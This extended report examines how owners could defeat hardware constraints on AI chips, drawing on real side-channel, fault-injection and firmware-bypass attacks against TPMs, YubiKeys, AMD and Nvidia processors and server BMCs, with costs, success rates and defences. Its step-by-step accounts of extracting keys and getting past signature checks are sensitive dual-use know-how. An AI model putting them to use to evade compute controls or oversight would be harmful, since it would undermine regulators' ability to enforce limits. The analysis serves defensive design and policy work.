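In the network attack, the researchers posed as a client of a virtual private network (VPN) server that used its TPM to prove its identity. They worked out the server's key by timing its replies over thousands of connections, without running any software on the server. An attacker with that key could impersonate the server. Intel's TPM took more than 100 milliseconds to sign, so the timing differences between signatures were large enough to detect despite network noise, though a noisier connection would make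 the attack harder.

Both TPMs ran outside the computer's main cores, Intel's as firmware on a small separate processor and STMicroelectronics' as a dedicated chip. The STMicroelectronics chip was certified, including for resistance to timing attacks, under Common Criteria, an international scheme in which accredited laboratories test security products. Owners could at least repair both TPMs, as Intel promised patches and STMicroelectronics announced certified firmware updates in *Information on ECDSA signature generation*.

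### Constant time and masking

The usual defence against timing attacks is code that takes the same time whatever the secret is. O'Connor and Poelstra (2025), in *Formal Verification of the Safegcd Implementation*, explain that "constant time" code never branches or looks up an array entry based on secret data. The algorithm they studied, which calculates inverses such as 1/k, can run its loop 724 times for every 256-bit number, even if fewer would be enough. Where a step has three possible results, the code calculates all three and then selects the right one without branching. These measures add computation to every signature.

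Constant-time code prevents a calculation's running time from revealing secrets, but its power use can still reveal them. *Sleep Reveals the Nonce* (2026) presents a power attack on ECDSA and reports that earlier physical attacks on ECDSA relied on flaws absent from constant-time code.

Masking, also called blinding, hides the secret itself by multiplying k by a random number m before a sensitive step and removing m afterwards. To calculate 1/k, for example, the chip calculates 1/(k × m) and multiplies the result by m. An attacker watching the chip might learn k × m, but this is useless if m is random and as long as k, because any k could have produced that product.

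### Listening to a YubiKey

Roche, who works at the French security firm NinjaLab, chose the YubiKey 5 as his main target. People plug this small device into a computer to log on to websites. The website sends a random challenge, and the YubiKey signs it with a private key held in its Infineon chip, much as an AI chip would answer a regulator's challenge. The login standard doesn't let a user see or choose that key, so Roche started with a programmable smart card, the Feitian A22, which contained a similar Infineon chip and let him load his own keys.

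He found the leak in the part of the signature where the chip calculates 1/k. He found no weakness in the preceding step, the multiplication by k, which had failed in the TPMs. To calculate 1/k, Infineon used the extended Euclidean algorithm, which divides one number by another, then divides the smaller number by the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is zero. If only remainders after division by 101 are kept, finding the inverse of 7 takes three divisions, with quotients 14, 2 and 3, while finding the inverse of 62 takes seven. Anyone who knows all the quotients can run the process backwards and recover the starting number.

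On Infineon's chips, the time for each division depended on the numbers involved, and a probe above the chip could pick out the individual divisions. These timings let Roche work out the number the chip was inverting. Infineon had masked k, so this number was k × m, but the mask m was only 32 bits long, so a computer could try all of its about 4.3 billion possible values.

The attacker needs the device for a few minutes and has to open its plastic case, which took Roche between a few seconds and a few minutes on two new YubiKeys. The chip's package can stay closed. His equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer. For the YubiKey he used a more expensive oscilloscope, which added about €30,000, though he was confident that the cheaper one would have been enough. Calculating a key took about 24 hours, and he expected better software to cut this to less than an hour. An attacker has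 to repeat the measurement and calculation for every key on the device.

Developing the attack took far longer than carrying it out. Roche began in early 2022, gave up in the summer of 2023 and succeeded in the spring of 2024. In *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, Kondziela (2025) describes how the security firm NCC Group tried to repeat the work in two weeks with a home-made probe. The firm captured the signal but ran out of time before recovering a key. The published method had clearly made the measurements much easier, but the analysis still needed specialists.

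### What about 80 certifications missed

Roche estimates that the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years, during which Infineon's chips and their cryptographic code passed about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the top two of the scheme's five levels for resistance to attack. Unlike Roche, the evaluators had access to the source code.

The figure of 80 overstates the independent scrutiny. The certificates covered 19 chip models in four families, which apparently shared the same inversion code, and one laboratory, TÜVIT, did all the evaluations. Outside specialists also thought the algorithm was safe. Researchers had repeatedly attacked a binary variant of it, but *Revisiting and Evaluating Software Side-channel Vulnerabilities and Countermeasures in Cryptographic Applications* (2019) classed the ordinary version as secure against attacks on a program's control flow. Roche knew of no earlier side-channel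 attack on it.

The one earlier hint of this leak came in 2019, when Moghimi and colleagues noticed that an Infineon TPM took varying amounts of time to sign. They found no link between the signing time and the value of k. The variation may have come from the divisions that Roche later exploited, and the short mask may have hidden its link to k.

Certification had evidently made chipmakers defend against known attacks, but it was much less reliable at finding new ones. The rest of Infineon's signing code withstood Roche's attacks, and STMicroelectronics states that its products certified against side channels calculate 1/k with a different, constant-time algorithm, so EUCLEAK does not affect them.

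### Which devices could be repaired

Infineon had a working patch by July 2024, three months after Roche reported the flaw. The patch makes the mask as long as k. Owners of some products could not install it.

Nobody can update a YubiKey's firmware, so every YubiKey 5 with a version earlier than 5.7 will remain vulnerable. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03 Infineon ECDSA Private Key Recovery* (2024) defends this policy on the grounds that updates can introduce new vulnerabilities. Yubico has used its own cryptographic code in the keys it has shipped since May 2024. The company rated the flaw as moderate and offered no replacement programme. The flaw also affected Yubico's YubiHSM 2, a small hardware security module. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) confirms that it affected Swissbit's iShield Key 1 as well.

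Infineon's TPMs could accept new firmware. Roche had not completed the attack on a TPM, but he saw the same pattern of divisions in its emissions. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) then issued three new certificates for TPMs with repaired software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. One certificate's record, BSI (2024), is dated 2 October, a month after Roche published, and lists the changes only as optimisations and bug fixes. The BSI told heise online that updates could fix some other products, but that the risk in the rest might have to be managed in other ways. It had already concluded that German identity cards were not vulnerable.

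An owner who extracts a key before installing the update can keep signing with it afterward, until verifiers stop accepting it.

### Keeping a coprocessor's key secret

Two fairly simple measures would protect a safety coprocessor against a timing attack like TPM-FAIL. The coprocessor could send every reply after the same delay, set longer than its slowest signature takes. It has to add the delay itself, because the owner controls the host computer and could remove a delay added there. It could also limit how often it signs. If it signed one report a day, an owner would need about 3.4 years to collect the 1,248 signatures used to break Intel's TPM.

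Neither measure would stop EUCLEAK, since the probe picks up emissions from the calculation itself and a few signatures are enough. A sealed enclosure would be more useful because an attacker would have to get a probe close to the chip without setting off the tamper response, although Roche leaves open how much farther away the probe could be. Power cables have to cross the enclosure wall, so the coprocessor would still need a full-length mask and a filtered supply.

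Roche and Yubico both advise people to keep using vulnerable YubiKeys, because they are still safer than logging on without one and an attacker first has to get hold of the device. But the owner of an AI chip already has the chip and can spend months on the measurements.

A coprocessor with public code would also be easier for outsiders to check. Infineon offered Roche a TPM with the patched software, but he declined because he could hardly confirm the fix without the source code. Petrie and Aarne's plan to publish the guarantee processor's design would remove that obstacle.

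If every chip has its own key, the owner has to repeat the attack on each one. At ten minutes of measurement per chip, 100,000 chips would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly eight people working for a year, plus the time to get past each enclosure. A leading AI developer could afford that, so unique keys would not stop a determined owner from attacking a whole cluster. However, each stolen key exposes only one chip's identity, which a regulator can revoke.

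If every chip of a model shared a key, the same leak from one chip would compromise them all. An attestation key that identifies only a product's type carries a similar risk. Yubico warns that an attacker who recovers a YubiKey's attestation key could build a fraudulent device that passes as genuine.

The embedded off-switch has no private key to steal, since its main design stores only a public key. A flexHEG guarantee processor needs a private key to sign reports. It would also check signatures on licences and updates, and its designers should protect that code from side channels too. Infineon had left its signature-checking code unprotected because it involves no secret, and Roche used that code to learn how the company's signing code worked.

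## Fault injection: AMD's secure processor and the RP2350 challenge

EUCLEAK only measured a security chip that was working normally. An owner with physical access can also cause errors in a chip, and a well-timed error during start-up can let unapproved firmware run on a safety coprocessor. That firmware can then read out the coprocessor's key or ignore the limits the coprocessor was meant to enforce.

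### How an invalid signature passes

During secure boot, the processor checks the firmware's signature, then runs an instruction that stops the boot if the signature is invalid. If that instruction fails, the processor continues to the next one, which starts the firmware. A very short drop in the supply voltage can cause this failure, just as lower voltages caused calculation errors in Plundervolt. The attacker can then run firmware with an invalid signature without breaking the cryptography.

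Most of these glitches do nothing or crash the chip, so the attacker restarts it and tries again, often thousands of times. The best target is the read-only code that runs first, because it runs so soon after power-on that each attempt is short. If a glitch defeats a check in later firmware, the manufacturer can issue an update that checks twice, but it can't update the read-only code in chips it has already sold.

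### AMD's secure processor

AMD's server chips contain a separate security core, the AMD Secure Processor, which has its own memory. It holds the encryption keys of confidential virtual machines and signs their attestation reports, so it is one of the closest existing analogues to a safety coprocessor. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) broke into it on Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3 chips, all the generations that then supported confidential virtual machines.

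The secure processor's read-only code loads a public key from an ordinary flash chip on the motherboard and compares the key's hash with one stored in the silicon. It then uses the key to check the next layer of firmware. The team put their own key in the flash chip, signed their own code with it, and lowered the voltage during the comparison. When the glitch worked, the secure processor accepted their key, so their code passed the signature check.

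The attacker has to open the server, rewrite the flash chip and solder wires to the motherboard. The equipment was a $30 microcontroller and a $12 programmer. The attack adapts VoltPillager, which sends commands straight to the voltage regulator on an Intel processor's circuit board and works even where an update has disabled the software control that Plundervolt used. On AMD's server boards, the secure processor and the main cores had separate regulators. This separation protects a coprocessor from software, but not from an owner who can wire into the regulator.

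The team could make just over 1,100 attempts an hour. With the timing tuned for each chip, about one attempt in 500 to 800 succeeded, so the average wait was less than an hour. Tuning took longer, but the first success on each chip came in under six hours, and afterwards the attack ran unattended.

Once their own code was running, the team loaded modified firmware onto a Zen 2 system. The firmware ignored a customer's ban on debugging, which let them decrypt the memory of a protected virtual machine. The customer's attestation check would still pass, because the report describes the virtual machine and the change was in the secure processor's firmware. The team also copied out the read-only code, and the copy from a Zen 2 chip showed them how AMD encrypted firmware on Zen 3.

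The researchers obtained the attestation keys of all three chips. As proof, they signed the title of their paper with the keys and published the signatures, which anyone can verify with public keys from AMD's servers.

Zen 3 defended against stolen keys by tying each signing key to the firmware version. The chip starts with a secret for version 255, the highest possible. Hashing it once gives the secret for version 254, hashing again gives 253, and so on. In simplified form, firmware version 10 receives the result of 245 hashes. Because the hash is practically impossible to reverse, that firmware can derive the secrets of older versions but not of newer ones, so a key stolen through an old flaw is useless against a customer who insists on the latest version.

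The weakness was that only the signature protected the version number in the firmware file against changes. The team had already bypassed the signature check, so they labelled their own code version 255. The chip then gave them the secrets for every version, including versions AMD had not yet written.

### Why one chip's key affects the others

A customer can check that a genuine AMD chip signed an attestation report, but usually doesn't know which chip to expect, because the cloud company decides where to run each virtual machine. An attacker can therefore buy a server chip, extract its key at home, and use it to sign a report about a different computer.

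Buhren and Krachenfels describe how an administrator could exploit this without touching the victim's server. Cloud companies move running virtual machines between computers, and on Zen 3 a helper program can handle the move. With a forged report, the administrator could get the customer to trust a malicious helper, which would then receive the key to the virtual machine's memory. AMD had no way to limit the lifetime of these keys.

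As with TEE.fail, a regulator's register of chips would not stop an owner from extracting keys from the registered ones. At $42 per chip, the equipment to attack 100,000 chips at once would cost $4.2 million, before labour. The owner could remove the equipment after stealing a key. But to keep running altered firmware, the owner must repeat the glitch after every restart, so the equipment would probably stay in the server, where an inspector might find it.

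AMD acknowledged the findings but made no official statement. The team proposed that future chips derive the signing key from a fingerprint of the firmware, so that altered firmware would get a different key and could not produce a valid report. An owner could still switch off a constraint on such a chip but could not hide this from a regulator who required regular reports. The drawback is that every update, even a harmless one, would change the key.

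### A public challenge

AMD's secure processor had no effective defence against glitches. Raspberry Pi's RP2350 microcontroller (a small, simple computer on one chip) had several, and the company paid people to attack them.

Raspberry Pi's *Can you hack our new chip?* announced the contest in August 2024. The company offered $10,000 to the first person who, within 30 days, could recover a secret from the RP2350's one-time-programmable memory, which stores the chip's keys and security settings. When nobody did, the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. In January 2025, its *Security through transparency* reported four valid entries. The company had promised one prize but paid each of the four winners $20,000. Hextree, a security firm Raspberry Pi had hired to test the chip, found a fifth attack.

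The RP2350's defences were strong for a chip that costs about a dollar. Four glitch detectors restart the chip if they detect a disturbance. A "redundancy coprocessor" helps the start-up code check its values and the order of its steps, and adds random delays. The security firm IOActive, one of the winners, thought the RP2350 might be among the most secure general-purpose microcontrollers on sale.

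| Method | What it achieved | Why the defences missed it | Revised chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting power to the settings memory | The chip misread its security settings and allowed debugging | The detectors did not monitor that power supply | Fixed |
| Voltage glitch | The chip skipped an instruction and restarted into unsigned code | The detectors were tuned to a faster clock than the one in use | Fixed |
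| Laser pulse | The signature check covered different, validly signed data | The fault was too localised | Fixed |
| Two electromagnetic pulses (Hextree) | The chip failed to lock the memory holding the secret | The faults were too localised | Fixed |
| Ion beam (IOActive) | Direct reading of pairs of memory cells | There was no fault to detect | Not fixed |

To detect power failures, the RP2350 regularly read a known test value from the memory that held its security settings. Aedan Cullen found that if he cut the memory's power just after such a read, the memory kept returning the test value. The check therefore still passed, but the chip also read the test value as its security settings, and that value happened to turn debugging on.

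Marius Muench's voltage glitch worked because the code that received a restart command was protected against faults, but the code that carried it out treated its instructions as safe. The attack looked simple afterwards, but he described it as a months-long project with many dead ends.

IOActive's method showed only whether at least one of two neighbouring cells held a 1, so it did not recover the full secret. Raspberry Pi suggests storing each secret bit as a pair, 01 or 10, which an attacker using this method cannot tell apart.

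At the end of July 2025, Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* announced a revised chip. By changing some of the wiring layers, the company replaced the read-only start-up code and repaired the circuit around the settings memory. It stopped making the old version and withdrew unsold stock. But it had already sold more than half a million boards, and those with the original chip keep the old start-up code. Users of those boards can block two of the attacks by changing settings, though one of the changes disables firmware updates over USB. On a constrained AI chip, the person who would have to change the settings is the likely attacker.

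### Twelve years of the Xbox One

A games console is a useful comparison for a constrained AI chip because the maker has to defend it against the buyer. Microsoft released the original Xbox One in 2013, and nobody publicly demonstrated a break of its hardware security until March 2026.

Markus Gaasedelen attacked the Xbox One's read-only start-up code with two voltage glitches in quick succession. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) reports that one glitch skipped the code that sets up memory protection, and the other interfered with a copying step so that the processor jumped to data he controlled. *Xbox One* (2026), from the German fan site Xboxdynasty, reports that about one attempt in a million succeeded, so a test could run for days. The console also inserted random delays, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* (2026) explains that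 he used power measurements and other signals to time the glitches. Microsoft can't patch the flaw in existing consoles, but the later One S and One X have extra defences and are not affected.

Twelve years is far longer than the 2.7 to 3.9 years for which Epoch AI estimates a generation of AI chips stays useful for frontier development. But that figure overstates how long such defences would last against a more determined attacker, such as an AI developer prevented from using a billion dollars' worth of chips. Windows Central's *The original Xbox One has reportedly been jailbroken* (2026) notes that many people saw little need to hack the console, because Microsoft offered a mode in which owners could run some of their own software.

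### What the defences cost

Glitch detectors work only if designers make them very sensitive. IOActive's *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI Countermeasures Part 1* (2025) measured how often a voltage glitch disrupted a simple test program without setting off the RP2350's detectors. With the detectors effectively off, the best rate was almost 14%. The next setting made no difference, and the one above it still let through almost 7%. At the most sensitive setting, the rate fell to about one in 625,000. At 30 attempts a second, an undetected glitch would still succeed in less than six hours on average, though IOActive worked in ideal laboratory conditions and thought a real attack might take months.

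Slower restarts also help. At the pace of the AMD attack, about one attempt every three seconds, 625,000 attempts would take about 23 days. Slow restarts would barely affect a data centre, which rarely restarts its chips, but the chip itself has to impose the delay.

A detector adds circuitry, and a very sensitive one could mistake normal changes in power for an attack and restart the chip in the middle of a job. Each detector also covers only certain places on the chip and certain power supplies, and Buhren and Krachenfels think some glitches might have a shape that a given detector misses. They consider a 2020 Nvidia patent application for circuits that monitor one another's power supplies promising, but the application doesn't show that Nvidia has built them into any product. Moving the voltage regulator inside the chip would not solve the problem either, because an attacker can use electromagnetic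 pulses without access to the power supply.

**Repeated checks** add some code and running time, which matters little during start-up. On Zen 3, about one attempt in 775 succeeded. Defeating two independent checks, each with those odds, would take about 600,000 attempts, or 22 days. Defeating three would take about 46 years.

The calculation is too optimistic when an attacker can perfect one glitch before adding another. Hextree's double fault on the RP2350 worked with what Raspberry Pi called "reasonable reliability". The company concluded that it had overestimated how hard it is to inject several faults, even when the timing varies. Random delays are meant to vary the timing, but Hextree found that side-channel measurements could reveal when a delay ends, so an attacker can wait until then to inject the fault.

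**Lockstep** means running two identical processor cores on the same instructions and halting if their results differ. A glitch that makes one core skip an instruction causes a mismatch. Designers usually run one core slightly behind the other, so that a single disturbance hits them at different points in the program. The main drawback is the need for a second core. Petrie and Aarne suggested a flexHEG guarantee processor with 1/192 of a Blackwell chip's computing power. Duplicating all of it would take roughly another 0.5% of the chip's capacity, which is acceptable, and only the parts that start the processor and sign its reports strictly need duplicating. Lockstep does not protect against reading a key directly from memory, and an attacker could aim a laser at the circuit that compares the two cores.

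### Do thousands of checks change the odds?

Whether the thousands of security blocks in Petrie's off-switch design help against glitching depends on whether the attacker can keep partial successes.

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, each of the 10,000 blocks keeps its own allowance, which falls only when the block does work. An attacker therefore doesn't have to fool every block at the same instant, which would be hopeless. An owner could leave the chip idle and glitch it repeatedly, and each attempt could make a few more blocks accept a false licence. Suppose one voltage drop reaches every block and fools each with the Zen 3 odds of one in 775. The first attempt would unlock about 13 blocks, and after roughly 7,100 attempts only one block on average would still be locked. Unlocking a single block would take an average of 775 attempts, so the attack on all 10,000 would take only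 about nine times as long.

This estimate uses odds from a different kind of chip and assumes that a failed glitch doesn't force a restart, which would reset every allowance to zero. AMD's processor restarted after every failed attempt. Random timing would also slow the attacker, making the attack take about 100 times as long if each block made its check at one of 100 possible moments.

Petrie's suggestion that a block should clear its allowance when it detects a glitch would be more effective. If each glitch had an even chance of clearing a block the attacker had already unlocked, blocks would lock again far faster than the attacker could open them, and only about 0.3% would be unlocked at any time. The large number of blocks would then make the attack impractical, provided that the detectors worked as well as assumed. The drawback is that a disturbance in the data centre's power supply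 could also clear the allowances, stopping the chip until its owner obtained new licences.

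## Firmware: Nvidia's hash-rate limiter, AMD's microcode check and server management controllers

An attacker using a glitching rig or an electromagnetic probe has to work on each chip separately, but a bypass for a firmware check can be distributed as a download. Owners used such downloads to defeat Nvidia's hash-rate limiter, the closest precedent for limiting what a GPU may compute. Nvidia introduced the limiter in 2021 to make its gaming cards less attractive to cryptocurrency miners.

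### Half speed for miners

Miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum earned coins by repeating a calculation called a hash as fast as they could, which GPUs did very well. Smith and Cutress (2021), in *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*, reported that a top gaming card could earn about $15 a day. Miners bought cards by the pallet, leaving few for gamers.

Nvidia responded with its next card, the GeForce RTX 3060. Wuebbling (2021), in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, announced that the card's drivers, the software through which a computer operates it, would check for "specific attributes" of Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about 50%. Nvidia would sell miners a separate line of cards with no display outputs. The company had commercial reasons too, since miners had flooded the market with used cards when an earlier boom ended. It later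 named the limit Lite Hash Rate, or LHR.

Smith and Cutress saw an obvious weakness in putting the limit in the driver, because every miner could use a single altered copy. Nvidia replied that the driver did not work alone, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia* (2021) quotes a company spokesman describing a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's own firmware. Nvidia didn't publish the details, but signatures were central to the scheme. Editing the limit out of the driver would invalidate Nvidia's signature, and the card would reject the altered driver. Owners couldn't easily edit the card's firmware either, because Nvidia had encrypted it since the previous generation. The most they had managed was to load firmware from a different card.

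Ethereum mining was fairly easy to recognise because it spends nearly all its time reading from random places in memory, which games and most other programs don't do. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*, never saw the limit slow down anything else on the RTX 3060.

According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*, Nvidia first said that nobody could hack the software to remove the limit, then narrowed the claim to "end users" being unable to remove it from the driver.

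### A genuine driver without the limit

Nvidia caused the first failure itself, within three weeks of the card going on sale. It released driver 470.05 to developers and people testing new versions of Windows without much of the code that throttled Ethereum mining. The cards accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it, as Smith (2021) explains in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. Nvidia said it had accidentally included code meant for internal development, and it withdrew the driver. But copies were already in circulation, and the driver had no expiry date.

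The damage was partial because the driver ran only on Windows, while large mining operations mostly used Linux, and because some of the other checks still worked, including one on the width of the card's connection to the computer. An unthrottled RTX 3060 could make about $5 a day in profit, so removing a 50% limit was worth very roughly $25,000 a day to anyone with 10,000 cards.

Nvidia could not make existing owners give up the faulty driver, so in May 2021 it began shipping cards whose firmware required a minimum driver version, 466.71 for most models. It also extended the hash-rate limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, as Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. Cards of those models already sold kept their full hash rate, because their owners could stay on old drivers.

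A minimum version is a form of rollback protection, which stops a device from going back to older code. In the firmware scheme that Petrie and Aarne describe, the chip keeps a number in secure memory and runs only firmware with a higher number. Without rollback protection, an owner can reinstall any old release with a known flaw.

The accident with driver 470.05 shows a limitation of checking only for a minimum version number. A card that required at least version 466.71 would have accepted 470.05. To block one bad release in the middle of a sequence, the manufacturer needs another method, such as a list of banned versions or a new hardware identifier that the bad release doesn't recognise.

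### Getting past the detector

The next bypass came on 15 August from the developer of NBMiner, a popular mining program, according to TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021). The program reached up to 41 million hashes a second on an RTX 3060 Ti, which could compute about 60 million without the limit. Liu's *NBMiner Partially Cracks Nvidia Anti-Mining Limiter, Restores 70% Performance* reports that it worked on Windows and Linux with Nvidia's latest drivers, so miners didn't need a leaked or altered driver. Another program, T-Rex, left the limit in place and used the idle 30% of the card to mine a second currency at the same time.

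On 7 May 2022, according to The Cryptonomist (2022), the mining company NiceHash announced a full bypass of the limiter. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* reports a test in which an RTX 3080 Ti went from 77 million to about 110 million hashes a second. The bypass did not at first work on the RTX 3050 and the 12-gigabyte RTX 3080, which had a newer version of the limiter. Later that year, NiceHash unlocked 90% of their hash rate, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

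| Date | What changed | Ethereum mining speed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Nvidia launches the RTX 3060 with the limit | About 50% |
| March 2021 | Nvidia releases driver 470.05 | Full speed on some Windows computers |
| August 2021 | NBMiner's partial bypass | Up to 70% |
| May 2022 | NiceHash's bypass for most cards | 100% |
| Later in 2022 | NiceHash's bypass for the last two models | 90% |

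The limit therefore lasted a little over 14 months on most cards. Nobody seems to have broken Nvidia's signatures in that time. The most important bypass programs ran on drivers that Nvidia had signed, and they apparently worked by keeping the limiter from recognising mining or fully throttling it. Nvidia could have improved the detector in a new driver, but miners with a working bypass had no reason to install it.

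This is discouraging for any constraint on AI chips that works by recognising forbidden jobs, because Ethereum mining was about as easy to recognise as a job could be. Its algorithm was fixed, since the network would have rejected the output of any other calculation, and miners could change only how their programs carried it out. An AI developer can change the model, the batch size and the order of the calculations, and still get a useful result.

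The limiter precedent is weaker evidence against other kinds of constraint. The limiter ran partly on the owner's computer and classified jobs by their behaviour, whereas a flexHEG guarantee processor would recompute a sample of the work the developer had declared. A licence that caps all of a chip's work would not need to classify it. Nvidia also had little reason to spend heavily on the limiter, since it still made money from the cards miners bought.

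### The theft of Nvidia's files

In late February 2022, between the partial and the full bypass, the criminal group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network. Web3 Is Going Great's *Hackers who stole data from Nvidia demand the chipmaker remove cryptomining limitations* (2022) reports the group's claim that it took more than a terabyte of data, including schematics, employees' credentials, and source code for drivers and firmware. According to Computing's *Hackers warn Nvidia to open-source their GPU drivers or face data leak*, the group first demanded that Nvidia issue firmware removing the mining limit from the whole RTX 30 series, and threatened to publish a folder of hardware files otherwise. On 1 March it added a demand that Nvidia make its drivers open source.

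The group also claimed to be selling its own bypass. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Hackers Threaten to Release Mining-Limiter Killer* doubted this, reasoning that a group with a working bypass would hardly need Nvidia to remove the limit. NiceHash released its full bypass about ten weeks after the theft, but the timing is the only evidence that the two are connected.

The demand matters more for AI chips than the claimed bypass. If a manufacturer can lift a constraint with an update, anyone who wants it lifted can try to blackmail the manufacturer without understanding the firmware. A foreign government might also blackmail the family of an engineer with access to the signing system.

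The stolen files included two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates, which let other people forge its signature on Windows programs but not on GPU firmware. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* reports that one had expired in 2014 and the other in 2018, but that Windows still accepted them for drivers. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* attributes this to an exception in Windows's rules for older certificates. Within days, criminals were using the stolen certificates to sign malware.

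Expiry dates are supposed to limit the harm a stolen key can do. They failed here because Windows had to keep running old drivers, and an AI chip designer would face similar pressure from customers with old equipment. An expiry date would also depend on the chip's clock, which the owner may be able to tamper with, so revoking stolen keys is more reliable.

### AMD's microcode check

An attacker doesn't need to steal a signing key if the signature check is weak, as it was for microcode on AMD's processors. Microcode controls how a processor carries out each ordinary instruction. AMD can fix some faults by releasing new microcode, which the computer loads each time it starts. AMD signs these updates because anyone able to load their own microcode could change what the processor does at a level below every program and the operating system.

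Researchers at Google reported a flaw in AMD's microcode signature check (CVE-2024-56161) to the company in September 2024 and made it public in February 2025. To save space, each processor stores only a short fingerprint of AMD's public key. The full key comes with the update, and the processor checks it against the fingerprint before using it to verify the signature. This method is common, and AMD's secure processor also uses it for its firmware key. It is safe only if nobody can construct another key with the same fingerprint.

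AMD had calculated the fingerprint with AES-CMAC, a function meant to let two parties who share a secret key detect changes to their messages. Anyone who knows the secret key can construct other inputs that give the same result. A processor has to contain that key to do the calculation, so one determined attacker with one chip could have extracted it for everybody. Nobody needed to extract it, because AMD had used an example key printed in a public American standard. The Google team made its own signing key that matched AMD's fingerprint, and the processors accepted microcode signed with it.

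As a demonstration, the team released a microcode update for AMD's third- and fourth-generation server chips that made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4. Cryptographic software uses random numbers to make keys, so a malicious version could make keys predictable without any obvious sign. The attacker needed administrator control of the host computer, outside any virtual machine, but no physical access or special equipment. Unofficial microcode disappears when the machine loses power, so the attacker has to load it again after a restart.

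The first notices covered all AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 4, sold since 2017. AMD added Zen 5 in April 2025. AMD delivered the fix through the same update mechanism that contained the flaw, replacing the fingerprint function with a stronger one. It also updated its secure processor so that the new check would be in place before the main cores could load anything. Attestation reports show whether a machine has the update, so a cloud customer can refuse machines without it.

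An owner could use this attack against the software version of flexHEG, which relies on the host processor's TEE. A regulator could block the method by requiring the fix, but anyone who noticed the flaw between 2017 and the fix could have exploited it. A valid attestation report from those years is therefore weak evidence that the processor behaved as AMD designed it.

### The small computer that runs the server

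Most servers contain a second, much smaller computer called a baseboard management controller (BMC). It has its own processor, memory and network connection, and runs even when the main machine is switched off. Technicians use it to restart a server remotely, read its temperatures and install firmware. Petrie and Aarne list it among the existing components that could host a safety function, partly because it already has access to information such as power use. In some newer servers, the BMC sits on a plug-in module that an operator can replace without changing the motherboard.

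The features that make a BMC convenient for administrators also make it valuable to attackers. In March 2025 the security firm Eclypsium published a flaw in MegaRAC, BMC software that the American company AMI supplies to many server makers. The flaw, CVE-2024-54085, let a remote attacker skip the login by sending a request that the controller treated as coming from inside the server. The attacker could then control the server, damage it beyond use or replace its firmware. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. Eclypsium confirmed it on machines including the HPE Cray XD670, which can hold eight H100s.

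AMI released a patch but could not deliver it directly to most servers, because it sells to manufacturers. Each manufacturer had to add the patch to its own firmware, and each data centre then had to install the update, which usually means taking the server out of service. In June 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. It was the first BMC flaw on the list.

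An owner of AI chips already has the BMC's password, so flaws in how the BMC checks its own firmware would be more useful to it than a way around the login. Supermicro, a large maker of AI servers, has had several such flaws. Nvidia's security testers reported the first, CVE-2024-10237, which Supermicro announced in January 2025. The controller was supposed to accept only firmware that Supermicro had signed, but a table inside the firmware file specified which parts of the file the signature covered, and an attacker could change that table. The attacker would move the genuine code to an unused part of the file, change the table to point there, and put altered code in the place from which the controller would start. The check would then pass because it examined the genuine code instead of the altered code.

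Supermicro released a fix that added restrictions on what the table could contain. In September 2025 the security firm Binarly showed how to bypass the fix (CVE-2025-7937) and showed a second flaw of the same type (CVE-2025-6198). The second flaw also got past a hardware check that should have caught altered firmware when the controller started. The laser attack on the RP2350 had the same effect, but the Supermicro attacker needed only an administrator's password and a modified file. Supermicro had to issue more updates.

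These flaws make an ordinary BMC a poor place for a constraint unless its designers rebuild the software. Nvidia seems to take a similar view. According to Gu and colleagues, the threat model for the H100's protected mode assumes that an attacker may use the BMC to change the GPU's settings. A guarantee processor placed in the BMC would therefore be part of a component that Nvidia treats as hostile. Petrie and Aarne add that a management module isn't on the main data path, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings.

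A BMC could still do the smaller job of reporting power use to a regulator as a cross-check on other evidence. If an owner falsified that record, a separate meter on the building's supply might expose the mismatch.

### What outsiders know about Nvidia's firmware

The processors inside the GPU are better protected than a BMC. Gu and colleagues traced the order in which an H100's processors check one another's firmware. The GPU's own read-only code checks the first piece of firmware, and on some boards a separate security chip, made by the American firm Microchip, checks it too. An attacker with a glitching rig may therefore have to defeat the checks on both devices.

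That firmware runs on a small start-up processor, which next checks the firmware for the control processor. The control firmware passes through ordinary memory, where an owner could alter it, so the start-up processor copies the first part before checking its signature. Once checked, the first part verifies the rest.

The GPU also combines a secret burned into the chip with fingerprints of its firmware to produce the key that signs its attestation reports. Buhren and Krachenfels had proposed a similar design for AMD's secure processor, so that altered firmware could not produce a valid report.

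The study found several gaps in the protection of traffic between the driver and the GPU. The GPU's memory-wiping commands are signed, so an attacker can't alter them, but the signals that report when the wiping has finished are unprotected. Some of the records that tell the security processor which commands to run next are also exposed. An attacker might use them to direct the processor to malicious commands, though command signatures may still stop those from running. The duration of large memory transfers reveals roughly how much data is moving.

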